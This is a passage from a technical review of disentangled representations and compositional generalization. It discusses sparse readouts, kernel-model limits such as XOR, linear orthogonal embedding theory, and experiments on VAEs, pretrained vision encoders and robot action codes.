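The advantage depends on the target. If the target is one tenth of the sum of all 100 factors, a linear predictor needs 100 weights of 0.1 on the disentangled code. On an entangled code, rotated so that one coordinate equals the target, it needs only a single weight of 1, and the lasso does better. Lachapelle and colleagues therefore assume sparse tasks, in which each target depends on only a few of the true factors.

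A simulation compared lasso and ridge readouts on disentangled and linearly mixed codes, using regression problems with 100 factors and 25 to 150 training examples. The lasso on the disentangled code generalized best when few factors mattered and examples were scarce. The test data came from the training distribution, so this is evidence about learning from few examples, not about distribution shift.

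Some of the benefit should carry over to distribution shift. A readout with zero weight on hue gives the same answer for cubes of any hue. But if every cube on the left is red and every cube on the right is blue in training, a readout can predict the side from hue alone with a single weight, so sparsity gives no reason to prefer position. A disentangled code puts position and hue in separate coordinates, but the training data have to determine which one the readout uses.

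Sparse readouts can also shape the encoder during training. In the main theorem of Lachapelle and colleagues, many tasks share one encoder, and each task has its own linear readout. If the encoder allows optimal predictions on every task, using readouts with no more non-zero weights on average than the true factors would need, then it is disentangled up to the order and scale of its coordinates. The theorem assumes that the tasks vary enough and that, for each factor, the tasks that ignore it together use all the other factors.

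An example with two factors, position $p$ and hue $h$, shows why. If some tasks depend only on position and others only on hue, each task needs one weight with the code $(p,h)$ and two with $(p+h,\ p-h)$. If every task depends on both factors in varying proportions, each task needs two weights with either code, so sparsity can't distinguish the codes. Lee, Jin and Aragam's condition on environments has the same form.

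The theorem is stated with an exact count of non-zero weights, which is impractical in training, so the algorithm uses an L1-type penalty instead. On 3D Shapes, a dataset of rendered objects with known factors, lasso readouts led the encoder to recover the individual factors when the penalty strength was suitable. Ridge readouts did not, as the rotation argument predicts. On miniImageNet, a benchmark for learning new classes of photographs from a few examples, a version of the method was competitive while using only a fraction of the features for each task. The true factors for those photographs are unknown, so the result doesn't show that the features were disentangled.

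### The missing corner

A sparse readout can ignore irrelevant factors, but many tasks require it to combine relevant ones. The smallest example has two factors, $z_1$ and $z_2$, that each equal 0 or 1. The code is $(z_1,z_2)$, which is perfectly disentangled. The readout is trained on $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, then tested on $(1,1)$.

An additive readout computes $c+\alpha z_1+\beta z_2$. If the target is the sum of the factors, fitting the three training examples requires $c=0$ and $\alpha=\beta=1$, and the readout correctly predicts 2 for the missing corner. If the target is XOR (exclusive or), which is 1 when exactly one factor is 1, the three training examples have the same targets as before. The readout therefore learns the same weights and again predicts 2, but the correct answer is 0.

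| Input | Sum | XOR | OR | Additive readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $(1,0)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $(0,1)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $(1,1)$, held out | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The first three rows are identical for all the targets, so a learner cannot determine the target from them. Predicting 2 is correct for the sum but wrong for XOR. Adding a term $\gamma z_1z_2$ to the readout would allow it to represent XOR, but $z_1z_2$ is zero in every training example, so gradient descent starting from $\gamma = 0$ never changes $\gamma$. The disentangled code makes it easy to express the assumption that the factors contribute separately, but whether that assumption is true depends on the task.

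### What a readout on a fixed code can generalize to

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, extend this example to a general theory. They study kernel models, which keep the representation fixed and train only a linear readout by gradient descent. The model's prediction is a weighted sum of similarities, $f(x)=\sum_i a_iK(x,x_i)$, where $K(x,x_i)$ is the inner product between the representations of the new input and of training input $i$. They assume this similarity depends only on how many factor values two inputs share. A code with one unit for each value of each factor meets this condition.

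In the two-factor grid, let the similarity be 1 for identical inputs, $s$ for inputs that share one value, and 0 for inputs that share none. The missing corner shares its first value with $(1,0)$, its second with $(0,1)$, and nothing with $(0,0)$. So

$$f(1,1)=s\,a_{10}+s\,a_{01}.$$

For any two-factor grid, the model's prediction for a new combination is the sum of one number that depends on the first factor's value and another that depends on the second's. This is true even if $s<\tfrac12$, when the model can memorize arbitrary training labels.

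Their theorem covers any number of factors. The prediction is a sum with one term for each group of factor values in the new input that occurred together somewhere in training:

$$f(x)=\sum_{J} f_J(z_J).$$

Here $J$ runs over those groups, and $z_J$ denotes the values in group $J$. They call this conjunction-wise additivity. It permits more than a sum of separate terms for each feature. Suppose a context cue determines which of two features gives the answer, and the test uses new pairs of feature values. If training included every context with every value of each feature, one term can depend on the context and the first feature, and another on the context and the second. Each term supplies the answer when its feature is relevant and is zero otherwise.

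The theory sorts familiar kinds of reasoning as follows:

| Task | New in the test | Possible for these models? |
|---|---|---|
| Add two hidden values | Pairs of items | Yes |
| Infer order: $A>B$ and $B>C$, so $A>C$ | Pairs of items | Yes, as a difference of ranks |
| Use the feature that the context selects | Pairs of features | Yes |
| The same, with several cues for each context | Pairs of cue and feature | No |
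| Infer equivalence: $A=B$ and $B=C$, so $A=C$ | Pairs of items | No |
| Multiply two hidden values | Pairs of items | No |

Equivalence has the structure of XOR, since the answer depends on whether two hidden labels match. The code in all these tasks records every factor exactly, so the limit doesn't come from a lack of information.

The failure on the equivalence task comes from training only the readout. When Lippl and Stachenfeld trained all the layers of a small network from very small initial weights, it learned the task and generalized to new pairs. Its hidden units developed identical weights for equivalent items, which the fixed code couldn't provide. The same network failed when it started from large weights, which keep its internal features nearly fixed. A convolutional network trained on pairs of handwritten digits also generalized to some extent, but only when the two digits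 were far enough apart in the image. Learning new features could not help with XOR on the three-example grid, where the training data contain no evidence for it.

### Memorization and shortcuts

"Possible" in the table means only that suitable weights exist. Gradient descent may find others. In the two-factor grid with the sum as target, fitting the three training examples gives

$$f(1,1)=\frac{2s}{1-2s^2}.$$

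With one unit per factor value, $s=\tfrac12$ and the prediction is 2, the correct value. The prediction drops to about 1.18 at $s=0.4$ and approaches zero as $s$ does. When $s$ is smaller, more of the representation's activity encodes whole combinations, and the readout uses that activity to memorize part of each training label. Nothing memorized about $(1,0)$ as a whole transfers to $(1,1)$. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorization leak.

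A disentangled input doesn't prevent the leak, because later layers can mix the factors again. Lippl and Stachenfeld show that after the code passes through wide layers with random weights, the similarity between two inputs still depends only on how many values they share. But the layers also increase the fraction of activity that encodes whole combinations, and with enough ReLU layers, the network approaches a look-up table.

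The size of the leak also depends on the data. In one task, two items each carry a hidden value from −4 to 4, and training includes only the pairs that contain a 0. At $s=0.4$, the model predicts two thirds of the correct sum for every new pair. If training instead includes all pairs that contain −4, 0 or 4, the proportion rises to about 86%. The theory implies that only the number of fully covered values matters, so covering the extremes gives no extra benefit, even though the test then requires no extrapolation.

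The other failure is a shortcut bias, which Lippl and Stachenfeld demonstrate with the context task. Each feature has six values, three for category 1 and three for category 2. The hardest test withholds every case in which the first feature indicates category 2 and the second indicates category 1. In the remaining data, the answer is category 1 in 18 of the 27 cases where the context selects the first feature, and category 2 in 18 of the 27 where it selects the second. Guessing from the context alone is therefore right on two thirds of the training cases, and a model can memorize the rest. This rule is wrong on every withheld case. The kernel models scored either 100% or 0% on the withheld cases, depending on how strongly the representation encoded pairs of values relative to single ones. When the test withheld fewer combinations, the rule was right on only 9/16 of the training cases, and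 many more of the representations generalized.

Here a change in depth or activation function can turn complete success into complete failure, even when the input code is equally disentangled. Lippl and Stachenfeld suggest that this sensitivity explains why experiments on disentanglement disagree so much.

Lippl and Stachenfeld found both failures in ordinary deep networks. They trained convolutional networks on handwritten digits, and residual networks and vision transformers on small photographs, with one image for each factor. On the addition task, predictions for new pairs were too small by a roughly constant proportion. Placing two digits closer together made the convolutional network's internal code more specific to the pair, and its predictions shrank further. On the context task, the networks did better than chance on the two easier splits and worse than chance on the hardest. The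 theory predicted the direction of these effects but not their size.

The theory fits actual disentanglement models less well. Lippl and Stachenfeld analysed codes from 1,800 of the models that Locatello and colleagues had trained on dSprites. Averaged over many versions of each task, the readouts behaved additively, and none generalized systematically on equivalence. But the predicted relation between $s$ and error on the addition task did not appear. The similarities in these codes depended on much more than the number of shared values. For example, neighbouring positions probably have similar codes, a kind of help that the theory excludes by design.

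A structured code is more likely to help when the task is only to read off one factor and ignore another. If the code has one unit per value, a readout that learns to tell red berries from green ones of a single shape can tell them apart in every shape. *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (2026) gives an experimental example with a network that learns several tasks at once through groups of units in which only the most active unit fires. Each group comes to represent the categories of one factor. Readouts trained on these codes generalized better than those of a comparison model, and their lead grew on a harder split that withheld combinations of categories. With 100 training examples, the readout reached a test AUC of 0.987, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

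### What perfect generalization would require

The results so far start from a code and derive what a readout can do with it. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) instead assumes that a model already generalizes to every combination of concepts, and derives what its embeddings (the vectors its encoder produces) must look like.

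In the setup of Uselis and colleagues, the encoder is fixed, and each concept has a linear readout trained by gradient descent on the usual classification loss. They require this system to have three properties: divisibility, transferability and stability. Divisibility means that for every combination of concept values, some region of the embedding space receives exactly those labels. Transferability means that readouts trained on any permitted subset of combinations classify every combination correctly. Stability means that readouts trained on different permitted subsets also assign the same probabilities to any given input.

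The main theorem concerns $k$ concepts with two values each. It holds if the permitted subsets are all those with $2^{k-1}+1$ combinations, just over half. It also holds if they consist of one anchor combination and the $k$ others that differ from it in a single concept. In either case, the three requirements imply that the embedding of a combination $c$ is a sum with one vector per concept,

$$z_c=\sum_{i=1}^{k}u_{i,c_i},$$

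and that the change from one value to the other, $u_{i,1}-u_{i,0}$, is perpendicular to the corresponding change for every other concept. The converse also holds in this setting, so embeddings of this form are sufficient as well as necessary.

With two concepts, both rules permit any three corners of the grid, and the theorem implies that the four embeddings form a rectangle. The proof uses the fact that gradient descent on this loss approaches the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. With the skewed code $(p+h,\ h)$, where $p$ and $h$ are each 0 or 1, a readout for $p$ fails if the combination $p=1,\ h=0$ is held out of training. The training examples with $p=0$ are at $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and the one with $p=1$ is at $(2,1)$. The widest-margin boundary is where the first coordinate equals 1.5, midway between $(1,1)$ and $(2,1)$, so the held-out combination at $(1,0)$ is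 on the wrong side. If $p=1,\ h=1$ is held out instead, the readout classifies it correctly, so the problem could easily go unnoticed with a single train–test split.

Exact right angles are necessary only because of the stability requirement. The slightly skewed code $(p+0.1h,\ h)$ still gives correct answers for both concepts whichever corner is missing, but the boundary and the probabilities change depending on which corner it is. Uselis and colleagues describe stability as an idealization that may hold only approximately in practice. The word "requires" in their title therefore applies to perfect, stable generalization from every permitted training set, and a useful model could fall somewhat short of that standard.

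They also prove that linear readouts can classify $k$ concepts correctly in all combinations only if the embedding has at least $k$ dimensions, however many values each concept has. This bound is relevant to models that store more features than they have dimensions, where linear probes can fail on new combinations.

### Measurements on pretrained vision models

To see how close existing models come to this structure, Uselis and colleagues examined encoders from the CLIP and SigLIP families, which learn from images with captions, and the DINO family, which learns from images alone. The main test images came from dSprites and two other datasets that vary known concepts systematically. For each concept value, they averaged the embeddings of all the images with that value, and measured how much of the variation in the embeddings a sum of these averages could explain. They kept only the part of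 each embedding that was used by linear readouts of the concepts, and rescaled it so that a few dominant directions couldn't inflate the result.

The sums explained between 40% and 60% of the variation, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. Directions for different concepts were also closer to perpendicular in the trained models, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained model. A similarity of zero would mean exactly perpendicular. Changes within the same concept had an average similarity of about 0.54. The predicted structure is therefore partly present, but the sums leave much of the variation unexplained.

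They then trained linear readouts on 10% of the combinations and tested them on a different 10%. Models whose embeddings were closer to a sum of concept vectors classified the new combinations more accurately on all three datasets. This correlation held when they varied the share of combinations used for training. The encoder was not retrained, and its pretraining data may have included similar images, so the test is closer to OOD1 than to OOD2.

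The correlation is compatible with the theory but doesn't show that the geometry causes the accuracy. The encoders also differ in architecture, training data and objective. A model that records the concepts more precisely would probably score higher on both measures, and informativeness confounds disentanglement scores in the same way. A stronger test would change one encoder's geometry while holding its information fixed, for example by skewing its embeddings with an invertible matrix before training the readouts.

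### Perpendicular directions or one unit per factor

Linear, orthogonal structure is a weaker condition than disentanglement in the sense of one coordinate per factor. Any code of the form $(g_1(p),\ g_2(h))$ has this structure, because each factor contributes a vector along its own axis. Every rotation of such a code also has it, including $(p+h,\ p-h)$, whose DCI disentanglement score is zero.

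Some papers use "disentangled" for a weaker property. In *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel use it to mean that the factors lie along orthogonal directions, so every unit can still respond to several factors. They prove that such representations emerge in agents that optimally solve many classification tasks at once.

The distinction affects how to interpret experiments that score encoders with DCI or MIG and then train linear readouts on them. A rotated code can get the lowest possible score and still support the same ridge readout as the true factors, so a weak correlation between these scores and accuracy under shift would not show that the arrangement of the factors is irrelevant. A high-scoring code, in turn, doesn't help with a target such as XOR if the training data don't show how the factors interact. Individual coordinates matter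 when the readout has an L1 penalty and the task is sparse, or when a person wants to identify the factor that a single unit tracks.

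## Experiments on predicting factors from images

In 2020 and 2021, several teams tested the expectation directly, using similar methods. They trained many encoders on images with known factors, scored the codes for disentanglement, fitted readouts to predict the factors, and tested those readouts on shifted images. The encoders were mostly VAEs, small by current standards, and the scenes were simple, so the results are now more useful for showing where a system fails under shift than for estimating how well a current vision model would do.

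### 1,080 encoders and one cube

Dittadi and colleagues trained 1,080 beta-VAEs on their simulated robot finger and cube. They varied $\beta$, the size of the code and the schedule for phasing in the KL penalty, and ran each configuration with ten random seeds. Half of the encoders trained on images with added noise. Half of all the models learned without supervision, and the rest used a version of the Ada-GVAE on 500,000 pairs of images that differed in exactly one factor. The network design from Locatello and colleagues' large study failed to capture all seven factors in these images, so the team built a deeper one with 23 convolutional layers in the encoder.

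How disentangled a model became depended largely on its training method. Of the models trained on pairs, 29% reached a DCI score above 0.99, while the unsupervised models learned entangled codes. The scores therefore covered a wide range, but the more disentangled encoders were usually the ones trained on pairs, and that training may have changed them in other ways.

For each frozen encoder, the team trained a separate readout to predict each factor. The two main kinds of readout were gradient boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with two hidden layers. The team rescaled every factor to run from 0 to 1 and averaged the absolute errors over all factors except the cube's colour, so the colour tests measured whether an unfamiliar hue worsens predictions of the other factors.

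| Test | Readout trained on | Readout tested on | Link between disentanglement and lower error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD1-A | Red cubes | The seven other training hues | Strong with trees, mild with MLPs |
| OOD1-B | Four high hues | Four low hues | Strong with trees, mild with MLPs |
| OOD1-C | Four hues | Four hues that alternate with them | Strong with trees, mild with MLPs |
| OOD2-A | All eight training hues | Four hues new to the encoder | Weaker, but noticeable with trees |
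| OOD2-B | All eight training hues | Photographs of the real robot | Minor at best |

In the OOD1 tests, readouts on highly disentangled codes made very small absolute errors, except for the MLPs in one test, which seemed to overfit. Disentanglement appeared to help MLPs only when it was very high.

The photographs came from a set of 1,809 labelled images of the real finger and cube. Adding noise to the encoder's training images significantly reduced the error on these photographs and on the new hues. It made no difference in the OOD1 tests, as expected, because the encoder had been trained on those images. With noise, the readouts located the cube in real photographs with a mean error below 5% on each axis. However, the team had partly anticipated the shift to photographs, since some of the noise consisted of smooth light and dark patches designed by eye to resemble the lighting in the real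 images.

More disentangled models also tended to be more accurate on familiar images and, among the models trained on pairs, to reconstruct images better. Reconstruction can therefore help to choose an encoder that transfers well, without needing labels. But informativeness could also explain the lower errors, and the study didn't adjust for it. When the team did so in its later robot experiments, the correlation vanished.

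### Why trees gain more than neural networks

A decision tree compares one coordinate at a time with a threshold. Suppose a cube has the entangled code $(p+h,\ p-h)$, where $p$ is its position, $h$ is its hue, and red has hue 0. For red cubes, both coordinates equal $p$, so a tree can separate the left half of the stage ($p<0$) from the right with one threshold on the first coordinate. But a cube at $p=-0.5$ with hue $h=1$ has the code $(0.5,\ -1.5)$, so the same tree wrongly places it on the right. A neural network can recover the correct position, $-0.5$, by adding the coordinates and halving the sum. With the disentangled code $(p,\ h)$, the tree's threshold works for every hue.

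Training on more hues helps the tree only partly. The boundary between left and right runs diagonally through the entangled code, so the tree has to approximate it with a staircase of thresholds. The training examples don't determine where the steps should go beyond the range they cover.

Dittadi and colleagues explain their results in the same way: trees are biased towards the axes of the code, whereas an MLP with enough data and capacity can undo the mixing. Another reason to discount the strong correlation with trees is that DCI scores commonly come from tree-based probes, so the score and the readout are both biased towards separate coordinates. The mild correlation with MLPs is probably the better guide to what a neural network gains from disentanglement, since the network's later layers can also combine coordinates.

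### Predicting values outside the training data

Schott and colleagues tested whether models could predict unfamiliar factor values, a harder task than the cube study's, in which no readout had to report an unfamiliar hue. They trained more than 2,000 models, covering 17 approaches, on dSprites, 3D Shapes, photographs of objects attached to a robotic finger (MPI3D), and a new set of generated faces that vary in smile, age and hair colour. Their disentanglement methods were the beta-VAE and three weakly supervised methods, including the Ada-GVAE. For these four methods, they froze the encoder and trained an MLP readout. The other approaches were supervised networks of many designs, some pretrained on large photo collections.

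The team trained networks on about 30% of each dataset and tested them on the rest. They measured accuracy with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 when the mean squared error equals the factor's variance. Scores were generally lower on the composition, interpolation and extrapolation splits than on a random split of the same data, and they fell most on the MPI3D photographs. Computer-generated images of the same scenes gave similar results, so real photographs were not the cause. Schott and colleagues suspect the cause is that the objects rotate in three dimensions and partly hide themselves. On 3D Shapes, the networks largely succeeded at composition and interpolation. Most of its factors are colours, and the floor, wall and object always appear in roughly the same places, so a network can read each colour from a fixed spot.

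The models made most of their errors on the unfamiliar factor. When only one factor took values not seen in training, they still predicted the other factors almost as well as on the random split, though less consistently. If models can do this without a disentanglement objective, that may explain why disentanglement mattered so little for the four new hues in the cube study, which measured error only on the familiar factors.

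For the unfamiliar factor itself, predictions moved towards the training average. Schott and colleagues measured this with the ratio

$$r=\frac{|\text{prediction}-\text{training mean}|}{|\text{true value}-\text{training mean}|}.$$

If training objects have sizes from 1 to 5 with a mean of 3, and the model predicts size 4 for an object of size 8, then $r=1/5$. A correct prediction gives $r=1$. Among the supervised and pretrained networks, few predictions reached 1. Different architectures also made similar mistakes. Outside the face dataset, their predictions for the unfamiliar factor correlated at 0.57 or higher with one another and at −0.48 or lower with the true values.

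Adding noise, blur, small distortions and random erasures to the training images did not significantly improve a convolutional network's average extrapolation. The noise in the cube study had helped encoders cope with images that looked different. Correctly predicting the size of an object larger than any in training is a different problem, and adding noise provides no examples of such objects.

### How the disentanglement results fit together

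Schott and colleagues report a correlation of 0.63 between DCI score and accuracy on their splits, though it varied by dataset and split. Yet the disentanglement methods did worse out of distribution than the plain supervised networks. In a separate experiment, the team gave the MLP readout the true factors instead of an encoder's output. The readout then generalized almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.996 on every split, including extrapolation.

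These results are compatible because they concern different parts of the system. The oracle experiment has no encoder that can fail, so the readout receives the correct size even for an object larger than any in training. The readout only has to copy that number, or reverse its sign in one version of the test. Its success implies that the other models were limited by the step of getting the right number from pixels, rather than by the readout. The pull towards the training mean is a failure at that step, which is also difficult for supervised networks.

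The supervised networks had an advantage unrelated to disentanglement, since they were trained end to end on factor labels. The disentanglement methods trained their encoders without these labels, then froze them and used the labels only to train the readout. Their lower scores may therefore reflect information missing from the encoders' representations, and are weak evidence that disentanglement itself lowered them.

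The correlation of 0.63 compares only the disentanglement models with one another. It accounts for about 40% of the variance in their accuracy, and the better models in one group can still be less accurate than those in another. Schott and colleagues computed DCI on the codes of test images as well as training images. An encoder that scrambles unfamiliar images would tend to score poorly on both DCI and accuracy, so part of the correlation may reflect only whether the encoder still worked on those images. It doesn't follow that a high DCI score on familiar images would have predicted which encoders kept working.

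The oracle result is also limited because the experiment covered only exact copies of the factors and changes of sign, while most identifiability theorems allow each coordinate to be a stretched version of its factor. Suppose an encoder outputs the cube of an object's size. An MLP can learn to take cube roots over the training range, but the training data don't determine what it does beyond that range. The MLP could then make wrong predictions even if the code stays perfectly disentangled on new images.

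### When the training factors are correlated

In most standard test datasets, the factors vary independently. In real data, they are usually correlated. For example, taller people usually have longer feet. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) proved that such correlation can make a VAE's training objective favor entangled representations over disentangled ones.

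Suppose position $p$ and hue $h$ are Gaussian with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. A VAE's reference distribution normally has independent coordinates, so $(p,\ h)$ can't match it. But the code $(a,\ b)$ from the impossibility theorem, which rotates the pair by 45 degrees, has variances of 1.8 and 0.2 and a covariance of zero. After rescaling, it fits the reference exactly. The two codes fit equally well when the factors are independent, but the entangled code fits better when they are correlated. Träuble and colleagues prove more generally that, when the factors are correlated, a model with a fixed reference distribution whose coordinates are independent can match the data distribution perfectly only if its code is entangled. The proof assumes that some smooth, invertible map turns the true factors into that reference.

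They then trained 4,260 models on versions of dSprites, 3D Shapes and MPI3D with one pair of factors correlated. Of these, 2,880 were unsupervised and used the same six VAE methods as Locatello and colleagues' study. On 3D Shapes with a strong correlation between object size and viewing angle, the networks typically learned the code that the theory predicts. One coordinate followed the direction in which size and angle change together, and another followed the perpendicular direction.

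To measure this, the team scored how hard two factors are to separate in the code, with higher scores meaning more entangled. The score for size and angle was 0.08 without correlation, 0.13 with a weak correlation and 0.38 with the strongest. The typical score for other pairs stayed at about 0.09. Correlation also raised the correlated pair's score on dSprites and MPI3D, but by much less. Standard disentanglement scores could miss a single entangled pair because they average over all the factors.

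A hundred labelled examples were enough to remove much of the entanglement. The team found the two entangled coordinates, fitted a linear regression from them to the two true factors, and replaced the coordinates with the regression's predictions. At the strongest correlation, the average score fell from 0.38 to 0.17, and using 10,000 labels lowered it only slightly more, to 0.15. At the next strongest, it fell from 0.26 to 0.10, close to the level of the other pairs. The method can fail if the mixing involves other coordinates, or if a factor has no natural order, as with some colour categories. In these cases, a nonlinear model can help.

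Training on pairs of images that differ in one factor worked even better, and often gave a perfect DCI score. The researchers preserved the correlation when they built the pairs, so when size changed alone, it usually changed very little. In principle, even a small change is enough to distinguish the true coordinates from rotated ones, because it changes only one true coordinate but both rotated ones. The method worked here even though the theorem behind it assumes independent factors.

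These repairs show that disentangled codes can be obtained from correlated data with modest help. The team judged the repairs by entanglement and by a measure of unfairness, which reflects how much information about a protected attribute leaks into predictions of another factor. The results are therefore not evidence of better predictions under shift.

The entangled codes were orderly even on some unfamiliar images. Träuble and colleagues took a model that strongly entangled size and angle and encoded images with combinations of the two that never occurred in training. The new codes extended the grid formed by the training codes, whose lines were slanted relative to the axes, and the decoder could reconstruct the images. A readout able to combine the two coordinates might therefore have predicted size and angle correctly, although the evidence is mainly visual inspection of a few models.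 *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) notes that earlier studies found the ability to compose new images largely unrelated to the degree of disentanglement.

### More images or more combinations

More recent work has looked more closely at how training data affect the learned representation. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained standard image classifiers from scratch to recognize two concepts at once, such as colour and shape. They controlled how many values each concept had and how many combinations appeared in training.

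When each concept had three values and training showed each value with two of its three possible partners, the networks were almost perfect on familiar combinations. On new ones, accuracy at recognizing coloured digits fell by about 78%. Accuracy fell far less for some concepts, such as the hue of objects in 3D Shapes, where the drop was only 17%. Another test used up to four times as many images but showed each value with only one partner, and accuracy on new combinations still fell by 60–80%. That test was nearly impossible to pass, because if every red object is a square and every square is red, no number of images can reveal which property a label refers to.

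Adding combinations to the training data helped, and the networks' internal representations changed as combinations were added. The team tested whether a linear probe trained on all combinations, including those withheld from the network, could recover both concepts.

| Share of combinations in training | Probe accuracy | Network's accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Below 80% | About chance |
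| 25–75% | 100% | 60–80% |
| Over 75% | 100% | Above 90% on most datasets |

In the middle range, the concept values of an unseen combination could be decoded linearly from its code, but the network's own output layer still predicted them incorrectly. The skewed codes in Uselis and colleagues' theory fail in the same way. Above 75%, each code was close to a sum of vectors, one for each concept value, and the vectors for different concepts were nearly perpendicular.

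Such a sum makes new combinations predictable from old ones. In a perfectly additive code,

$$z_{\text{blue, left}}=z_{\text{blue, right}}+z_{\text{red, left}}-z_{\text{red, right}},$$

so three familiar combinations determine the fourth. Uselis and colleagues prove that two combinations per value are enough for a linear classifier to generalize perfectly, provided that the concept vectors are as linearly independent as an additive code allows.

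The middle range is the best evidence in these experiments that informativeness, at least as measured by a linear probe, is not enough on its own. It does not prove that the additive structure produced the later gain, because the output layer had also trained on more combinations by then, which would have helped it even if the code had not changed. One could separate the two effects by taking encoders from different points in the table and fitting new output layers to all of them on the same few combinations. The accuracies are also somewhat optimistic, because the team chose each network's best checkpoint by its test set score.

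Large pretrained encoders fall in between. The team estimated concept vectors for CLIP and DINO models from two combinations per value, as the theorem suggests, and used them to classify new combinations. On every dataset, the best model exceeded 90% accuracy for some concepts, with CLIP stronger on colour and DINOv2 on shape, but no model approached perfect accuracy throughout. In a 2026 study of such encoders, Uselis and colleagues found that more additive codes also went with higher accuracy when text descriptions served as the classifiers. No readout was trained on the test concepts in that case, so the correlation doesn't depend on how the researchers fitted their probes.

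### A factored code for robot actions

*GDLAM*, from September 2026, applies disentanglement to robot video on a much larger scale. Its encoder produces a code for what changed between two consecutive frames. Each of the code's four blocks has its own variational bottleneck, and training penalties push the blocks to point in different directions. The code's DCI score, measured against seven dimensions of the robot's actual movements, is 0.88, compared with 0.49 to 0.60 for five earlier models retrained on the same data.

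To test generalization, the researchers used a linear readout that predicts the robot's action from the code. They first measured its error on held-out recordings from a dataset used in pretraining. They then applied it, without retraining, to four sets of simulated tasks that were new to both the encoder and the readout. GDLAM had the lowest error on the held-out recordings, and its error rose the least on the new tasks.

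The comparison between GDLAM and the five earlier models doesn't isolate disentanglement, because the earlier models also have less informative codes and different architectures, and four of them use discrete codes while GDLAM's is continuous. A one-block version of GDLAM, with a DCI score of 0.48, is a fairer comparison, but its code is also less informative than the full model's, with 0.94 bits about the action against 1.24.

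The robot experiments have the same limitation. The researchers changed only the source of the action codes in the training pipeline, which is a fair way to compare whole encoders. On a real robot, policies trained separately for eight desktop tasks succeeded in 53.1% of attempts with GDLAM's codes and 48.8% with the next-best model's. With 20 attempts per task, the difference is seven successes in 160 attempts.

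The researchers also ran ablations that each removed one component, and one of these would have been a much better control. Removing the penalty that keeps the blocks distinct lowered the DCI score from 0.88 to 0.61, but lowered the estimated information by only 0.03 to 0.08 bits across two sets of measurements. This variant therefore has nearly the same information in a more entangled arrangement, but the paper does not report its error on the unfamiliar tasks.

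## Experiments on generating new combinations

Drawing an image tests whether a network can do anything new with a separated code. This is a harder test than predicting one factor, because the decoder has to use all the factors together. If a model has learned to draw red triangles and blue squares from a code with separate coordinates for colour and shape, it should also be able to draw a blue triangle.

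### Held-out sets of increasing difficulty

In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) tested how far this ability extends by varying how much they left out of the training data. The easiest test, called recombination-to-element, excludes a single combination of all the factors from training, such as an ellipse with a particular size, angle and position. The model has seen the same ellipse slightly to the left and right of that position, so it can succeed by interpolating.

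Recombination-to-range removes a whole block of combinations. For example, squares appear only in the left half of the image, while other shapes also appear in the right. On dSprites, the dataset of flat shapes, this removes about a sixth of the images. Extrapolation tests, like those of Schott and colleagues, go further.

VAEs with highly disentangled codes could generate single combinations missing from training but failed when a whole range of combinations was missing. Some earlier reports of success may have come from the easiest kind of test, since those studies often left unclear which combinations they had excluded.

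The team then bypassed the encoder and gave the decoder the true factors as its code. The outcome was the same, so an imperfectly learned code can't be the whole explanation. Montero and colleagues concluded that disentangled codes help with interpretability and, in some tasks, with learning from fewer examples, but are not enough for the harder forms of generalization.

### Encoder or decoder

That experiment shows that a decoder can fail on a perfect code, but not whether the encoder would have produced the right code for a new combination. *Lost in Latent Space* (Montero, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) examined the encoder's codes.

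They needed codes that were disentangled enough for the correct location of each unseen image to be obvious. They therefore trained their networks on a composition task, in which the input is two images and the name of a factor. The network must redraw the first image with that factor taken from the second, for example the first image's heart in the second image's position. It encodes both images as $z_1$ and $z_2$ and combines them coordinate by coordinate,

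$$z_{\text{out}}=(1-c)\odot z_1+c\odot z_2,$$

where $c$ is close to 1 for the coordinates to replace and close to 0 elsewhere. The network also has to reconstruct the two input images. This training produced many highly disentangled models, and the ones the paper examines most closely typically scored above 0.95 on a measure based on DCI.

On the held-out ranges, the models usually got one factor right but the shape wrong. They generated an ellipse instead of a square, for example, or a sphere of the correct colour instead of a pill. The encoder also contributed to the errors by shifting the codes of unseen combinations towards those of familiar images. This shift was clearest on dSprites and 3D Shapes and less clear on MPI3D, a dataset of images of objects on a robotic finger.

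Two further tests isolated the encoder. In one, the team removed the decoder and trained the encoder to output the true factor values directly. In the other, they trained a complete model on every combination, froze its decoder, and retrained only the encoder with a range of combinations withheld. Because the decoder had already been trained on every combination, any remaining error had to come from the encoder. Both tests produced the same failures. Together with the 2021 result, they show that the encoder and decoder can each fail independently.

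Whether a model fails also depends on which factors the new combination involves. When the researchers withheld certain pairings of floor and wall colour in 3D Shapes, the models drew the missing pairings correctly. The models also succeeded on MPI3D when the withheld combinations paired certain shapes with one background colour. Floor and wall occupy separate parts of the image, so a network can learn each colour independently. Shape and position, however, jointly determine the same pixels, so a network has to learn how they interact. This explanation fits the finding that Schott and colleagues' networks successfully predicted colours in 3D Shapes.

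The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the easier floor-and-wall test withheld roughly 6% of the combinations, by the ranges given, and the pill test roughly 12%. The difference in results might also arise because shape is a category while position and hue are continuous, although a VAE with a discrete part in its code failed on the withheld squares too.

VAEs built on the group-theoretic definition of disentanglement represent a factor by how the latent code should move when the factor changes, and the same rule applies to combinations that were not in the training data. They modelled images of held-out combinations better than ordinary disentanglement methods on a simple dataset of squares, but not on dSprites or 3D Shapes. In some cases, the encoder placed an unseen combination correctly in the latent space, but the decoder rendered it badly.

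### Several bumps instead of one

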